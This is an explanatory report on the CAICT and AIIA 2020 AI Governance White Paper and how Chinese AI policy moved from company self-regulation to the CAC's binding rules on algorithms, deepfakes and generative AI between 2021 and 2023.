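# The CAICT AI Governance White Paper and its proposed path for Chinese AI regulation

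## CAICT and Chinese AI policy before the white paper

The AI Governance White Paper (人工智能治理白皮书) is a research report on how governments, companies and others should manage the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a Chinese government think tank, published it in September 2020 with an industry alliance that it leads. The paper is not binding, but think tank reports can influence regulation in China because the agencies that write technology rules get many of their ideas from think tanks, along with some of the experts who help draft the rules.

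In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) describes this process as a funnel with four layers. Events create a problem. The priorities of Xi Jinping and the Communist Party limit which answers are acceptable. Scholars, companies, journalists and think tanks then argue over solutions, and ministries turn some of those solutions into rules. Proposals often move back and forth between the layers. Sheehan singles out CAICT as a particularly influential think tank, partly because its staff have worked closely with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator behind most of China's binding rules on algorithms.

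### CAICT and its alliance

CAICT is a public research institution directly under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which oversees telecoms, electronics and much of manufacturing. It grew out of telecommunications and traces its work on Chinese telecoms standards to the 1950s. People in the industry still sometimes use its old name, the Chinese Academy of Telecommunications Research.

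Part of CAICT's job is to help officials write policy. In *产品服务导册* (2021), a brochure of its products and services, CAICT says it has led drafting support for 17 national-level documents and 112 ministry documents since 2013. It also says it supported the State Council's 2017 AI plan and MIIT's three-year AI action plan. These claims come from a sales document, and "support" could mean anything from a background memo to a full draft. Outside observers do confirm that CAICT has a role in policymaking. According to DigiChina's *Knowledge Base* (2018), a profile by an American project that translates Chinese technology policy, CAICT experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law and sat on key working groups of TC260, the national committee for information security standards.

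CAICT also tests and certifies equipment. It was a key technical certifier in China's 5G trials, and it is one of the outside bodies certified to take part in the state's cybersecurity reviews of network products. By 2021 it was advertising AI evaluations, consulting on AI standards and research on AI policy to governments and companies in its brochure. So CAICT has a stake in some of the policies it recommends, because it is well placed to sell tests if regulators decide that AI systems need them.

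How far CAICT speaks for its parent ministry, MIIT, is less certain. DigiChina reads CAICT's reports as showing how both bodies see a technology, and as an attempt by MIIT to gain influence over policy while other parts of the party-state compete to set its direction. Sheehan (2022), in *China's New AI Governance Initiatives Shouldn't Be Ignored*, cautions that observers often take CAICT's views for MIIT's. When CAICT began to promote tests for "trustworthy AI" in 2021, the ministry's leaders had issued no policy documents on the subject. A CAICT report is therefore decent evidence of what people around MIIT are thinking, but weak evidence of what the ministry has decided.

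The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), which co-published the 2020 white paper, was founded on 13 October 2017. Cheng (2017), in *China calls for AI alliance*, reported that at the inauguration a deputy head of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, urged companies and institutes to unite. Accounts of the founders differ slightly. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, describe a group of institutions led by four central agencies: the NDRC, the Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST), MIIT and the CAC. New America's *Translation* (2019) of an AIIA document, which relies on the alliance's website, puts CAICT at the head of the founding group. Both accounts can be true if CAICT organised the alliance and the agencies backed it.

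AIIA is nominally a business association. Luong and Arnold found that 511 of its 567 named members in March 2020 were companies, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. But state-owned enterprises and government bodies made up nearly half of the vice-chairs, compared with 9 percent of ordinary members. The alliance also runs competitions through which the government channels money to promising firms. In 2018, one medical AI start-up won a cash prize, research subsidies and 20 million yuan of investment from a state-backed fund. Luong and Arnold conclude that AIIA's activities probably follow the central government's priorities where these differ from the industry's. So although large companies have had a chance to contribute to the policy reports AIIA puts its name to, those reports are not independent statements of what business wants.

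### What a white paper counts for

CAICT's white papers, and the "blue books" it publishes alongside them, are research reports and create no legal duties. They can be confused with the white papers that China's State Council, the cabinet, issues through its information office to set out official positions.

The National People's Congress, the national legislature, or its Standing Committee passes laws, which courts and agencies enforce. Ministry rules (部门规章) rank below laws and State Council regulations. A ministry or regulator issues them within its own field and can back them with limited penalties. Standards are technical specifications, such as how to measure a system's accuracy. China makes some national standards mandatory, but most are voluntary and gain force when a regulator refers to them or a buyer demands them. Industry associations can also write standards, so a body such as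 AIIA can turn its preferences into specifications that companies can test against.

Even voluntary standards for AI were at an early stage in mid-2020. On 27 July, five agencies, including MIIT, MOST and the CAC, issued a guide to building a system of AI standards. According to Huanqiu's *五部门印发《国家新一代人工智能标准体系建设指南》* (2020), the agencies wanted preparatory research by 2021 on more than 20 key standards, on subjects including ethics, and a first version of the whole system by 2023.

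Legal scholars sort such instruments into hard and soft law. Hard law consists of statutes and regulations that bind people and carry penalties. Soft law covers principles, pledges and voluntary standards. No court or regulator enforces these directly, but people may follow them out of conviction, to protect their reputation or to head off stricter rules. *人工智能软法治理的优化进路* (Zeng, Liang and Zhang, 2024), an article on improving soft-law governance of AI, sets out the trade-off as Chinese scholars see it. AI risks spread quickly and are hard to predict, and hard law alone is too rigid to deal with them. Soft law is flexible, leaves room for experiment and lets many parties take part, but it lacks authority and binds only weakly, and nobody supervises its implementation. The article proposes combining the two, with hard law supporting soft law and some mechanism to ensure that soft law is implemented.

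### What existed by mid-2020

Chinese AI policy started with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. Most of the plan is about promoting growth, including research programmes, industrial targets, talent and military-civilian cooperation. But it also sets a timetable for norms and laws, with the same three dates as its economic goals (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

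| Target year | Norms and laws | Size of core AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | Over 150 billion yuan |
| 2025 | First system of AI laws, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security | Over 400 billion yuan |
| 2030 | More comprehensive system of laws, norms and policies | Over 1 trillion yuan |

The plan also lists what such rules should cover. The State Council asked for research on civil and criminal liability, privacy and property, and for a system to trace decisions and hold someone accountable for them. It wanted safety legislation to come first in fields where the technology was already fairly mature, such as autonomous driving and service robots. Supervision was to cover the whole process from an algorithm's design to its use, with one tier holding designers accountable and another overseeing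 applications. The State Council also promised tougher discipline for data abuse and privacy violations, alongside industry self-discipline.

All of these instructions applied to government departments, which had to divide up the tasks, set schedules and undergo yearly assessments. Companies acquired no new duties. The State Council placed the office for carrying out the plan inside MOST and made a high-level group on science reform responsible for promoting legislation, but it did not choose an agency to police AI products once they were on the market. The 2020 target was also loose, because "in some areas" could cover a great deal or very little, and the government could partly meet the target by publishing principles.

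CAICT's first substantial contribution on risk was its AI Security White Paper of 2018. The Chinese word for security, 安全, also means safety, and the paper covers both. In the passages that appear in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), the CAICT team divides the risks into six categories:

- **Network:** flaws and hidden backdoors in infrastructure and machine-learning software, and attacks that use AI.
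- **Data:** biased or tampered training data, and leaks of private information.
- **Algorithms:** faulty designs, and "black box" models whose decisions nobody can explain.
- **Information:** the use of AI to spread harmful content.
- **Society:** unemployment, damage to ethics and physical injury.
- **National security:** dangers to the military and to the political system, including through public opinion.

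The team treated AI as both a security tool and a source of danger. The uses the team wanted to promote included censoring online content and monitoring public opinion, so "AI security" here includes the security of the state's control over information.

The paper was a think tank's report and had no legal force, but its recommendations on law were fairly concrete. The team found that China's privacy provisions were scattered across different laws, and that nobody had clearly defined the liabilities of those who design, make, sell and use AI systems. It called for a single personal information law drawing on the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation. It also proposed trial supervision of recommendation systems, autonomous driving, service robots and smart homes, as well as security standards and outside bodies to assess products against them, work that CAICT itself does. The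 team was vaguer about how the state should organise supervision. It wrote that supervision "involves multiple government departments" and that the government should improve the arrangement, but it did not propose a lead department.

In May and June 2019, three Chinese bodies published ethical principles for AI. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute backed by MOST and the city government, released the *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* (2019) on 25 May, and leading universities and national research institutes endorsed them the same day. AIIA published a draft Joint Pledge on industry self-discipline on 31 May, and an expert committee under MOST issued the Governance Principles for a New Generation of AI on 17 June.

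The MOST committee was only a few months old. According to Liu (2019), in *China issues 8 principles for AI governance*, it was created in February 2019 to deal with the legal and ethical issues of AI. Its members came from universities, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and companies, including the online retailer JD.com and the facial recognition firm Megvii. They agreed on eight principles: harmony and human-friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusion and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance. The committee used "agile governance" to mean that those who govern AI should watch for problems, deal with them promptly and keep adapting their methods as the technology changes, without getting in the way of innovation.

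Some of the principles are detailed. On privacy, for example, the committee asked for procedures by which people can give and withdraw permission to use their data. But the English text, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences has posted, consists entirely of "should" sentences. The committee wanted mechanisms to hold developers and users accountable but did not say who would set them up. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a study by MERICS, a German research institute on China, calls the principles the most official statement of the Chinese approach to AI ethics up to mid-2021. They were still only an expert committee's advice, and companies faced no penalty for disregarding them. MERICS also warns against reading the committee's mention of human rights as an endorsement of liberal values, since Chinese leaders put social stability and the collective interest, as the party defines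 it, above individual freedoms.

The first nine articles of AIIA's Joint Pledge cover much the same ground as the MOST principles. Signatories would keep AI systems under human control, explain how these systems reach decisions, protect personal data and make clear who is responsible at each stage from research to operation. The next five articles go further and set out how companies should put these commitments into practice, by carrying out ethical reviews, writing codes of behaviour for their staff and gradually building up supervision within the industry. Under Article 11, they would also help write standards that make principles such as explainability and privacy measurable, and develop the capacity to assess systems against them. Outsiders need some such measure to tell whether a company is keeping the pledge.

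Yet the pledge was voluntary, and the text that AIIA opened for comment until 30 June 2019 was a draft. New America noted that it was unclear whether all of the alliance's members would sign a final version. Signatories would promise to obey the law, which already bound them, and to "accept society's supervision". AIIA kept the right to revise and interpret the text. The draft includes no complaints procedure, regular reporting or sanctions such as expulsion from the alliance.

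### Many principles and no enforcer

If a Chinese company had sold recruitment software in mid-2020 that ranked women below equally qualified men, the software would have conflicted with the MOST committee's principle of fairness and with Article 9 of the Joint Pledge, which rules out discrimination by gender. But neither text gave rejected applicants a place to complain, set a test for when a ranking counts as biased, or specified consequences for the seller. Binding employment law already prohibited sex discrimination, but it was aimed at employers. How to divide responsibility between the software's developer and the firm using it was the kind of question that CAICT's team had found unsettled in 2018.

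MERICS found the same large gap across the field between broad principles and the standards, laws or company procedures that would put them into practice. Other countries had this gap too, but MERICS considers it wider in China, where the state relies on AI for surveillance and is often a major customer of the companies that sign up to the ethics codes. Few of those companies had turned their commitments into internal procedures. Megvii set up an ethics committee, but one of the committee's listed members told MERICS they had never joined it.

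*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) describes how regulators worried about news feeds and face-swap videos took stopgap measures against particular applications between 2017 and 2020, while asking policy analysts and technical bodies close to the government to explore ways to regulate. The first detailed, binding rules on algorithms did not come until the end of 2021. In the summer of 2020, it was still undecided which agency would write them. MOST was responsible for the 2017 plan and the expert committee, MIIT oversaw the industry and CAICT, and the CAC controlled online content.

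## What the September 2020 white paper says

In September 2020, when no single agency was yet in charge of AI rules, CAICT and AIIA identified companies as the main governing entities for the near term. MERICS, citing the Chinese text, reports this in half a sentence as evidence of the weight China's leadership puts on corporate self-regulation. MERICS does not describe the paper's definition of AI governance, the risks it covers, its survey of foreign approaches or its recommendations for China. Readers would need the Chinese text to check these points and to learn whether the paper gave companies specific duties or deadlines. The foreign documents and Chinese cases below are context for the paper, not a summary of it.

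In the finding about companies, "main" allows for other actors, and "near term" suggests that CAICT expected the arrangement to change. MERICS adds that regulators ultimately set the rules.

Self-regulation in China is also narrower than companies deciding for themselves what is acceptable. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of Chinese, European and American frameworks, groups government-backed white papers with voluntary technical standards as soft law. It describes this soft law as a way to get industry to regulate itself and to align company practice with the state's objectives.

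### What companies were already doing

By 2020, large technology companies had been involved in Chinese debates on AI governance for several years. In 2017, three parts of Tencent, including its research institute, wrote a book on AI with CAICT that contains one of the earliest detailed Chinese discussions of AI safety. According to MERICS, Baidu and Tencent also sent proposals on AI ethics directly to the country's leaders. The white paper gave the leading role to companies, which made up most of AIIA's membership. This is a reason to check how well companies were performing that role, though it doesn't make the paper's finding wrong.

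The companies had mostly produced codes of ethics. Baidu, Tencent and the facial recognition firm Megvii had each published one, and all three stress technical robustness and safety, human oversight, privacy and accountability. MERICS considers Tencent's 2018 code the most detailed by any Chinese company up to 2021. Tencent wanted AI to be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable, and it raised specific issues such as algorithmic transparency.

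Companies were also doing technical work on some of these problems. They studied how to train models without exposing personal data and how to protect them against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input slightly so that the model misreads it. Baidu had a laboratory studying such attacks on self-driving cars. Baidu also joined ten other large companies, from several countries, in proposing how to apply the car industry's existing safety standards to automated driving.

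This research shows that companies had the expertise to find and fix technical faults. It is weaker evidence that they would govern themselves, because a company can publish a method for protecting privacy and still leave it out of its products.

### Foreign approaches in 2020

When CAICT and AIIA wrote the white paper, there were many international principles for AI but very little binding law specific to it. In *AI原則の体系化と今後のガバナンスの方向*, dated 2 October, Ichikawa (2020) described governments around the world drawing up AI principles because the technology could disrupt jobs and social values. Ichikawa wrote that some were beginning to turn the principles into concrete regulatory systems.

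The most prominent international documents were at different stages:

| Document | Status in September 2020 | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| AI Principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies (May 2019) | Voluntary; the G20 had based its own principles on them | The OECD revised them in 2024 |
| European Commission's White Paper on AI (February 2020) | A consultation that floated binding requirements for high-risk uses | Led to a proposed regulation in April 2021 and to the AI Act, in force since August 2024 |
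| White House guidance to US agencies on regulating AI (January 2020) | A draft that warned agencies against needlessly hampering innovation | Final version in November 2020 |
| UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI | Experts were drafting it | Member states adopted it in November 2021 |

China took part in only some of this work. As a G20 member it endorsed the group's principles, but it was not involved in the OECD principles or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body launched in 2020. MERICS finds this unsurprising, given that both emphasize democratic values and human rights. But the G20 text keeps the OECD's language on those values and rights, so the endorsement reveals little about how the Chinese government would apply the principles at home. At UNESCO, Chinese experts led work on a consensus about AI in education and helped draft the ethics recommendation.

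MERICS points out that parts of the 2019 principles by MOST's expert committee closely resemble European Union guidelines, and infers that Chinese researchers were using European work. The resemblance is mostly in the wording of values such as privacy and fairness. By 2020 the European Commission was considering going further and making companies meet legal requirements before they could sell a high-risk system. The draft American guidance instead encouraged agencies to consider voluntary standards and pilot programmes before writing new rules. On the one point that MERICS reports, CAICT's near-term approach was closer to the American draft than to the European plan, although the Chinese state has far more informal influence over its companies.

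Chinese policy researchers also had a diplomatic reason to study foreign rules. *Shaping AI's Future?*, an article on China's role in global AI governance, traces a long argument in Beijing over whether to follow Deng Xiaoping's advice to keep a low profile and never claim leadership. The 2008 financial crisis strengthened the case for a more active policy, and Xi Jinping adopted one after 2012. AI looked like a good field in which to try it because its rules were still unwritten, whereas those of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank had been fixed for decades and were hard to change. Chinese scholars broadly agreed that the country should offer "Chinese solutions" before others settled the rules for AI.

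The article argues that geopolitical rivalry and the liberal values behind many of the new bodies left China little room to lead. But China's ambition to do so helps explain why a think tank under an industry ministry would survey international principles. Such a survey could supply ideas for domestic rules and show Chinese negotiators where they might have some influence.

### Facial recognition, from company to state

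Facial recognition is an example of companies governing first in practice. At the World AI Conference in July 2020, two months before the white paper came out, Megvii's chief executive, Yin Qi, said that his company had been the first in the world to use facial recognition in finance, five years earlier (Xinmin Weekly, 2020). He said that Megvii had no industry standard or law to follow, and that it governed the technology while developing it.

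In July 2019 Megvii set up a committee on AI governance, which Yin described as the first at any Chinese AI company. Yin said it was needed because AI kept conflicting with ethics and the law, and these "time bombs" might destroy a company that failed to clear them away. MERICS reports that the committee was supposed to make recommendations to the board based on internal investigations and a whistleblowing procedure, but MERICS could not establish whether the committee had changed anything.

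There were also questions that no committee inside a company could answer. Yin thought the most important was who holds the rights to the data in a picture of someone's face, which affects how companies write contracts and what happens in a dispute. Though a prominent advocate of corporate governance, Yin also called for state action at the same conference. Yin said that AI companies needed ways to exchange and price data, and that the law and national standards would have to provide a basis because private deals between companies would not be enough.

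Some of the pressure came from the public. In a 2019 survey cited by MERICS, over 70 percent of respondents were worried about privacy violations from facial recognition. The same year, a visitor sued a Hangzhou wildlife park for introducing face scans at its entrance, and won. Lawmakers then tightened the rules on biometric data in the Civil Code and in regulations on personal information. Standards bodies drafted a national standard for facial recognition data, and several cities restricted the technology or considered doing so. For about five years before most of this happened, banks and their customers had relied largely on the developers' own judgement.

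The same steps took months with the face-swapping app ZAO. Users objected to how it handled privacy and copyright almost as soon as it came out in August 2019. Regulators told its parent company to fix the problems, and WeChat, Tencent's messaging platform, restricted some access to the app on security grounds. Officials soon issued rules that required online services to review and label audio and video made with deep learning, and that banned its use for fake news. WeChat's response is some support for relying on companies, since a platform can cut off a product much faster than a ministry can write a rule. But WeChat acted only after a public outcry, and against another firm's product.

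Some fields depended more on companies than others. Self-driving cars were subject to national rules on road testing, and regulators planned a basic system of standards by 2025, so companies such as Baidu were working alongside the state. In medicine, officials mostly treated AI as medical equipment and tested it for safety and data security, but not for bias, such as in a diagnostic system trained on patients from only some social groups. Hospitals had ethics committees, but these did not oversee the technology companies that built most of the systems, so the developer's own checks for bias might be the only ones.

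### The case against relying on companies

Such checks were probably rare, since MERICS found few companies with internal procedures to back up their codes. Companies were also reluctant to pay for slow and expensive safeguards, and it was unclear whether their declarations affected product development or only their reputations. MERICS does not claim to have audited the companies internally, so it may have missed some safeguards, though companies with such procedures would have had good reason to advertise them.

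CAICT's position has a serious defence, stated most fully in Jiang (2025), *分布式 AI治理*, an article on "distributed" AI governance that is not about the white paper itself. Jiang argues that regulators understand complex, specific uses of AI far less well than the organisations and people involved in them, that businesses have stronger incentives to develop technology than officials have to govern it, and that central rules take much longer to form than the technology takes to change. Jiang wants groups of willing organisations to agree on rules among themselves and use technical means to show one another that they are complying. Their reasons for joining would include reputation, competition and the shared standards of technical communities. The state would step in where AI causes serious problems of safety, ethics or values.

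Megvii's early years fit the first part of this argument well. In 2015 a regulator would have had trouble writing sensible rules for facial-recognition payments, and the company knew most about how the system could fail. Even MERICS accepts that it is logical for the firms that build AI to take the lead in finding its harms, and that fear of regulators and the public gives them a reason to.

The part about incentives is less convincing for 2020. Concern for its reputation makes a company keep its promises only if outsiders can tell whether it has, and the codes of that period gave them little to check. Jiang's proposal depends on technical proof of compliance, which neither the codes nor AIIA's draft pledge provided. The companies' leading role is easier to defend if CAICT meant it to last only until soft law had the legal backing that Zeng, Liang and Zhang call for.

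The state soon stopped leaving AI governance to companies. In *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径*, Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025) analysed Chinese policy texts from 2017 to 2024, including plans, laws, standards and statements of principle. They found that hard law dominated and soft constraints were too weak. They recommended that AI users join the managers, researchers and suppliers already at the core of AI governance. By 30 June 2026, according to *Solutions for frontier AI safety*, 988 generative AI services had completed the CAC's filing procedure, in which providers submit a service to the regulator.

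Tighter regulation of companies does not address MERICS's other objection, to what they sell to the state. Megvii had one of the most developed governance committees in the industry, but MERICS lists it with Yitu, SenseTime and CloudWalk among firms associated with software for tracking ethnic minorities. The speech recognition company iFlytek provided technology that helped police monitor communications in minority languages. Alibaba developed software that could identify Uighurs in images and videos, and several Chinese surveillance projects required suppliers to offer that ability. In Xinjiang, where MERICS estimates that at least one million Muslims are in detention camps, such tools supplement ordinary policing.

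A company that refused this work would lose sales and government goodwill, and MERICS found that many firms did not seem troubled by it. Chinese leaders, who put stability first, also see no contradiction between this work and their ethical principles. In 2018, CAICT itself recommended using AI more in public security.

Jiang's division of labour does not work for surveillance, because it reserves the gravest cases for the state, which is also the customer for the software. The people whom the software singles out are not customers, so they cannot switch to another supplier. The data protection rules being developed at the time restricted what companies could collect but left the government almost free to use personal data for policing.

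## Trustworthy AI and the first binding rules, 2021 to 2023

The ethics codes that Chinese companies had published by 2020 contained little that outsiders could check. CAICT began turning principles such as fairness into testable properties, under the name "trustworthy AI". Meanwhile, the CAC wrote China's first detailed, binding rules on algorithms.

CAICT's interest in testing predated 2021. In the year of the white paper, CAICT later reported, AIIA published guidelines on trustworthy AI and the results of its first assessments, which covered 16 commercial systems from 11 companies. In April 2021, CAICT opened an official evaluation programme and invited companies to submit products, according to Sheehan's MacroPolo commentary *Beijing’s Approach to Trustworthy AI Isn’t So Dissimilar from the World’s* (2021). Three months later, CAICT published a framework for trustworthy AI.

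### The 2021 framework

The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by CAICT and JD.com's research lab JD Explore Academy, sets five requirements for AI systems: reliability and controllability, transparency and explainability, data protection, clear responsibility, and diversity and inclusiveness.

*Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a CAICT slide presentation, matches the requirements with practical steps. For reliability and control, a company tests how well the system withstands attacks and makes sure a person can take over. For transparency, it assesses whether people can understand the system's decisions. Data protection includes reviewing how the company collects, uses and stores data. To make responsibility clear, the company keeps logs, tests whether it can trace what the system did and sets up a way to compensate people. For inclusion,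 it uses a broad sample of data and tests whether the system treats users fairly.

The techniques that CAICT and JD recommended include two that protect data, federated learning and differential privacy. In federated learning, several organisations train one model without pooling their records. Each trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinator, which combines them. Differential privacy adds random noise to a calculation, so that including or removing any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a small factor. An outsider who sees the result therefore learns very little about any individual.

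Neither technique helps much when an attacker manipulates a system's input. CAICT gives the example of a pattern stuck on a stop sign that makes a self-driving car read it as a speed limit. The requirements can also conflict. For instance, adding noise to protect privacy tends to make a model less accurate. CAICT acknowledged in 2022 that most research dealt with one requirement at a time and that improving one alone could worsen performance on others. A buyer therefore can't learn much from a privacy certificate about whether a product is fair or hard to fool.

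CAICT and JD also called on policymakers for more legislation on trustworthy AI and for commercial AI insurance. Insurance would complement testing, because an insurer has to judge how risky a system is before setting a price. They also advised caution in research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The rest of the framework is mostly about products that companies were already selling.

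Sheehan found that the five requirements almost exactly match a framework the consulting firm Deloitte had published a year earlier, and are also close to the OECD's definition. CAICT was clearly following foreign debates. But the similarity makes CAICT's own influence harder to trace, because a Chinese regulator who wanted explainable algorithms could have found the idea in many places.

In November 2021 CAICT issued its first certificates for trustworthy facial recognition. Sheehan thought such certificates might speed up work on understanding how algorithms reach decisions or become a way for officials to collect fees, depending on how rigorous CAICT's tests were. A certificate does not fully protect a company from legal trouble, but it gives the company a sense of where regulation is heading and helps it sell to the government.

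### What CAICT changed in 2022

CAICT's *Artificial Intelligence White Paper* (April 2022) treats trustworthiness as one of three directions for AI, alongside technical innovation and engineering. Its governance chapter cites the 2020 white paper for a general model in which government, industry bodies, companies and the public govern AI together, using both soft and hard law.

By 2022 CAICT described a new stage in which hard law was catching up with soft law and regulators were concentrating on particular uses, especially self-driving cars, medicine and facial recognition. Its main foreign example was the European Union's draft AI Act of April 2021. China had no general AI law, but CAICT argued that the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, together with the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law, gave the country a firm legal basis for governing what AI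 is built on.

CAICT also narrowed the leading role that it and AIIA had given companies in 2020. It now called them the main force in putting trustworthy AI into practice, which is closer to carrying out requirements than to setting them.

CAICT's most specific new proposal was a way to classify AI systems. It criticised laws and policies in Europe, North America and China because they either asked regulators to grade systems by risk without giving them a method, or only listed examples, which would not cover new kinds of product. CAICT suggested dividing systems by autonomy into those that assist people, those that share the work with people, and those that are fully autonomous. Each type would have three levels of risk (medium or low, high, and ultra-high), based on the system's importance and how much harm it could do.

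This produces nine categories, but CAICT set no thresholds between them. Software that ranks job applicants for a recruiter to review would presumably count as assisting people. Whether it is high-risk depends on how a regulator weighs the harm to rejected applicants, and CAICT's proposal gives no more guidance on this than the laws CAICT criticised.

### Three approaches to governing AI

In January 2022 Sheehan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described three approaches to AI governance in the Chinese bureaucracy. The CAC wrote binding rules for online algorithms. CAICT developed tests and certificates. MOST issued ethical principles and encouraged companies and research institutes to set up their own review committees.

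Sheehan judged the CAC's approach the strongest and most mature. CAICT's was at an early stage and did not yet have a ministry's backing. But the CAC was about to require companies to explain how their recommendation algorithms worked, and Sheehan expected CAICT to provide the tools the CAC would need to judge those explanations.

The approaches had already begun to mix. In September 2021 the CAC and eight other bodies issued a three-year plan for governing online algorithms. Sheehan thought the CAC was clearly the main author, but the plan also mentions trustworthy algorithms and company ethics committees, which were probably added for MIIT and MOST.

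Of the three approaches, MOST's relied most heavily on companies to supervise themselves, so it was the closest to what CAICT and AIIA had found in 2020. On 25 September 2021 MOST's expert committee published the Ethical Norms for a New Generation of AI, which apply to people and organisations that manage, develop, supply or use AI. The committee set six basic requirements, including fairness, privacy and human control, and 18 more specific requirements for these activities. The requirements were guidance, and no regulator could fine a company for ignoring them. Sheehan called this the lightest of the three approaches and thought it out of step with the state's increasingly hands-on treatment of technology companies.

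### The binding rules

Between 2021 and 2023 the CAC led the writing of three sets of rules.

| Rules | Issued by | Main duties of providers |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms, in force 1 March 2022 | CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and the market regulator | Promote approved content; let users turn recommendations off and delete the tags used to profile them; explain decisions that strongly affect users; avoid unreasonable price discrimination; protect the pay and rest of workers whose schedules algorithms set |
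| Deep synthesis (AI-generated or altered media), in force 10 January 2023 | CAC, MIIT and the Ministry of Public Security | Label synthetic content; review prompts and outputs; register users under their real names; remind users to get consent before they edit someone's face or voice |
| Interim measures on generative AI, in force 15 August 2023 | CAC and six other bodies, including MIIT and MOST | Use lawful training data; take steps against discrimination and inaccuracy; keep output in line with "core socialist values" |

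The rules on recommendation algorithms introduced a filing requirement, which the CAC reused in the two later sets of rules. The provider of an algorithm that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must tell the CAC how it trains and uses the algorithm, including which datasets it trained the algorithm on. The provider must also assess the algorithm's security and submit a report. When the CAC accepts a filing, it publishes a shortened version. Each algorithm needs its own filing, and Sheehan found that some companies had to make more than five for a single app.

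Much of the information companies file with the CAC comes from their own assessments, and officials were at first poorly equipped to judge it. In early meetings about the filings, officials reportedly showed little grasp of the technical details, and company representatives had to explain their algorithms with metaphors. An outside tester such as CAICT could help check the companies' assessments.

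The fines are small. For many breaches of the recommendation rules, regulators can warn a company and order it to fix the problem. If it refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The later rules rely mainly on penalties in existing laws. Losing users is a bigger threat to a large platform than these fines. In April 2018, before any of these rules existed, the CAC ordered app stores to stop offering the news app Toutiao for three weeks, and the founder of its parent company, ByteDance, publicly apologised.

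The CAC completed its rules on deep synthesis five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the interim measures on generative AI followed quickly. The deep synthesis rules already covered generated text, but the CAC had designed them mainly for deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio). In April 2023 it proposed that providers guarantee that both their training data and their chatbots' answers were "true and accurate". Sheehan thought this might be impossible, since chatbots sometimes generate false information and companies train them on text from millions of websites.

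Scholars and companies debated the draft, and the final version was much less restrictive. It requires providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, and it does not apply to research or to products that the public in China cannot use. The research exemption covers AGI, although CAICT and JD had recommended caution about AGI research in 2021.

Many Chinese scholars wanted general AI legislation, but that was further off. In June 2023 the State Council announced plans for an AI law, and two groups of academics responded with competing drafts, according to *Regulating AI in China* (McLellan, Leung and Qu, 2024).

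### Grading the evidence of influence

Several of these measures resemble what CAICT recommended in 2020, but resemblance can mean very different things. It helps to separate three grades of evidence:

1. A documented link, such as a citation or a record that CAICT staff helped to draft a rule.
2. A specific match in wording or instrument, close enough that coincidence is unlikely.
3. A general resemblance that the State Council's 2017 plan would explain just as well.

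None of the measures cites the 2020 white paper. Chinese regulations normally cite the laws they rest on and not think tank reports, so the binding rules could have drawn on the paper without citing it. The expert committee did name the sources for its ethical norms, which were the 2017 plan and its own 2019 principles, so the paper's absence there is stronger evidence that the committee did not rely on it.

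CAICT's best documented link to the rules is through their preparation, and it predates the white paper. Sheehan reports that in early 2019 the CAC asked AIIA to create a committee on AI and online content. CAICT led the committee in partnership with Zhejiang University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its first year the committee worked on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, the subjects of the first two sets of binding rules. It held workshops with companies and academics, collected examples of deepfake software and wrote technical requirements for recommendation systems. By 2020 AIIA was offering a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation based on those requirements.

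The committee also drafted a pledge in which companies promised to protect users' data, respect their right to choose and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". The recommendation rules contain similar duties. The match is fairly specific, but the duties may have come from other sources. In December 2019 the CAC had already told platforms to promote "positive" information and to adjust their lists of popular topics by hand. The E-Commerce Law of 2018 also addressed personalised pricing.

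The CAC regularly drafts rules with think tank experts, so CAICT staff likely contributed, but this general practice is weaker evidence than a record of who worked on a particular text.

Other provisions clearly began elsewhere. The protections for delivery workers followed a 2020 magazine article about algorithms that pushed riders into dangerous schedules. The requirement to label deepfakes dates from rules issued in November 2019. The term "deep synthesis" came from Tencent, which promoted it as a less alarming name for deepfakes until regulators adopted it. This is a specific match because the phrase was rare before 2020, its origin is known, and it appears in the title of the deep synthesis rules.

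The known recommendations of the 2020 white paper are less distinctive. It called for combining soft and hard law and for involving government, industry and the public, which almost any mixture of pledges and regulations would satisfy. The 2017 plan had already called for ethical norms, laws and industry self-discipline.

| Measure | Link to the 2020 recommendations | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical norms (2021) | Soft law that relies on companies | General resemblance; the committee named other sources |
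| Recommendation rules (2022) | Hard law, with self-assessment by companies | General resemblance; a documented link to CAICT's earlier committee work |
| Deep synthesis rules (2023) | Hard law, with some checks left to companies | General resemblance; the same documented link |
| Interim measures on generative AI (2023) | Hard law, with self-assessment by companies | General resemblance |

In the interim measures, the CAC and its partners promised to supervise generative AI by type and grade. This phrase is closer to CAICT's work of 2022, which had proposed sorting AI systems the same way. But CAICT had pointed out that the CAC's three-year plan of September 2021 already called for this approach.

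Policy on the role of companies soon moved away from the white paper. Sheehan describes the CAC as leaving much to self-regulation from 2015 to 2019 and then taking a tougher line from 2020 to 2022. CAICT and AIIA therefore put companies first just as the CAC was starting to rely less on self-regulation. The CAC published its draft rules on recommendation algorithms eleven months after the white paper.

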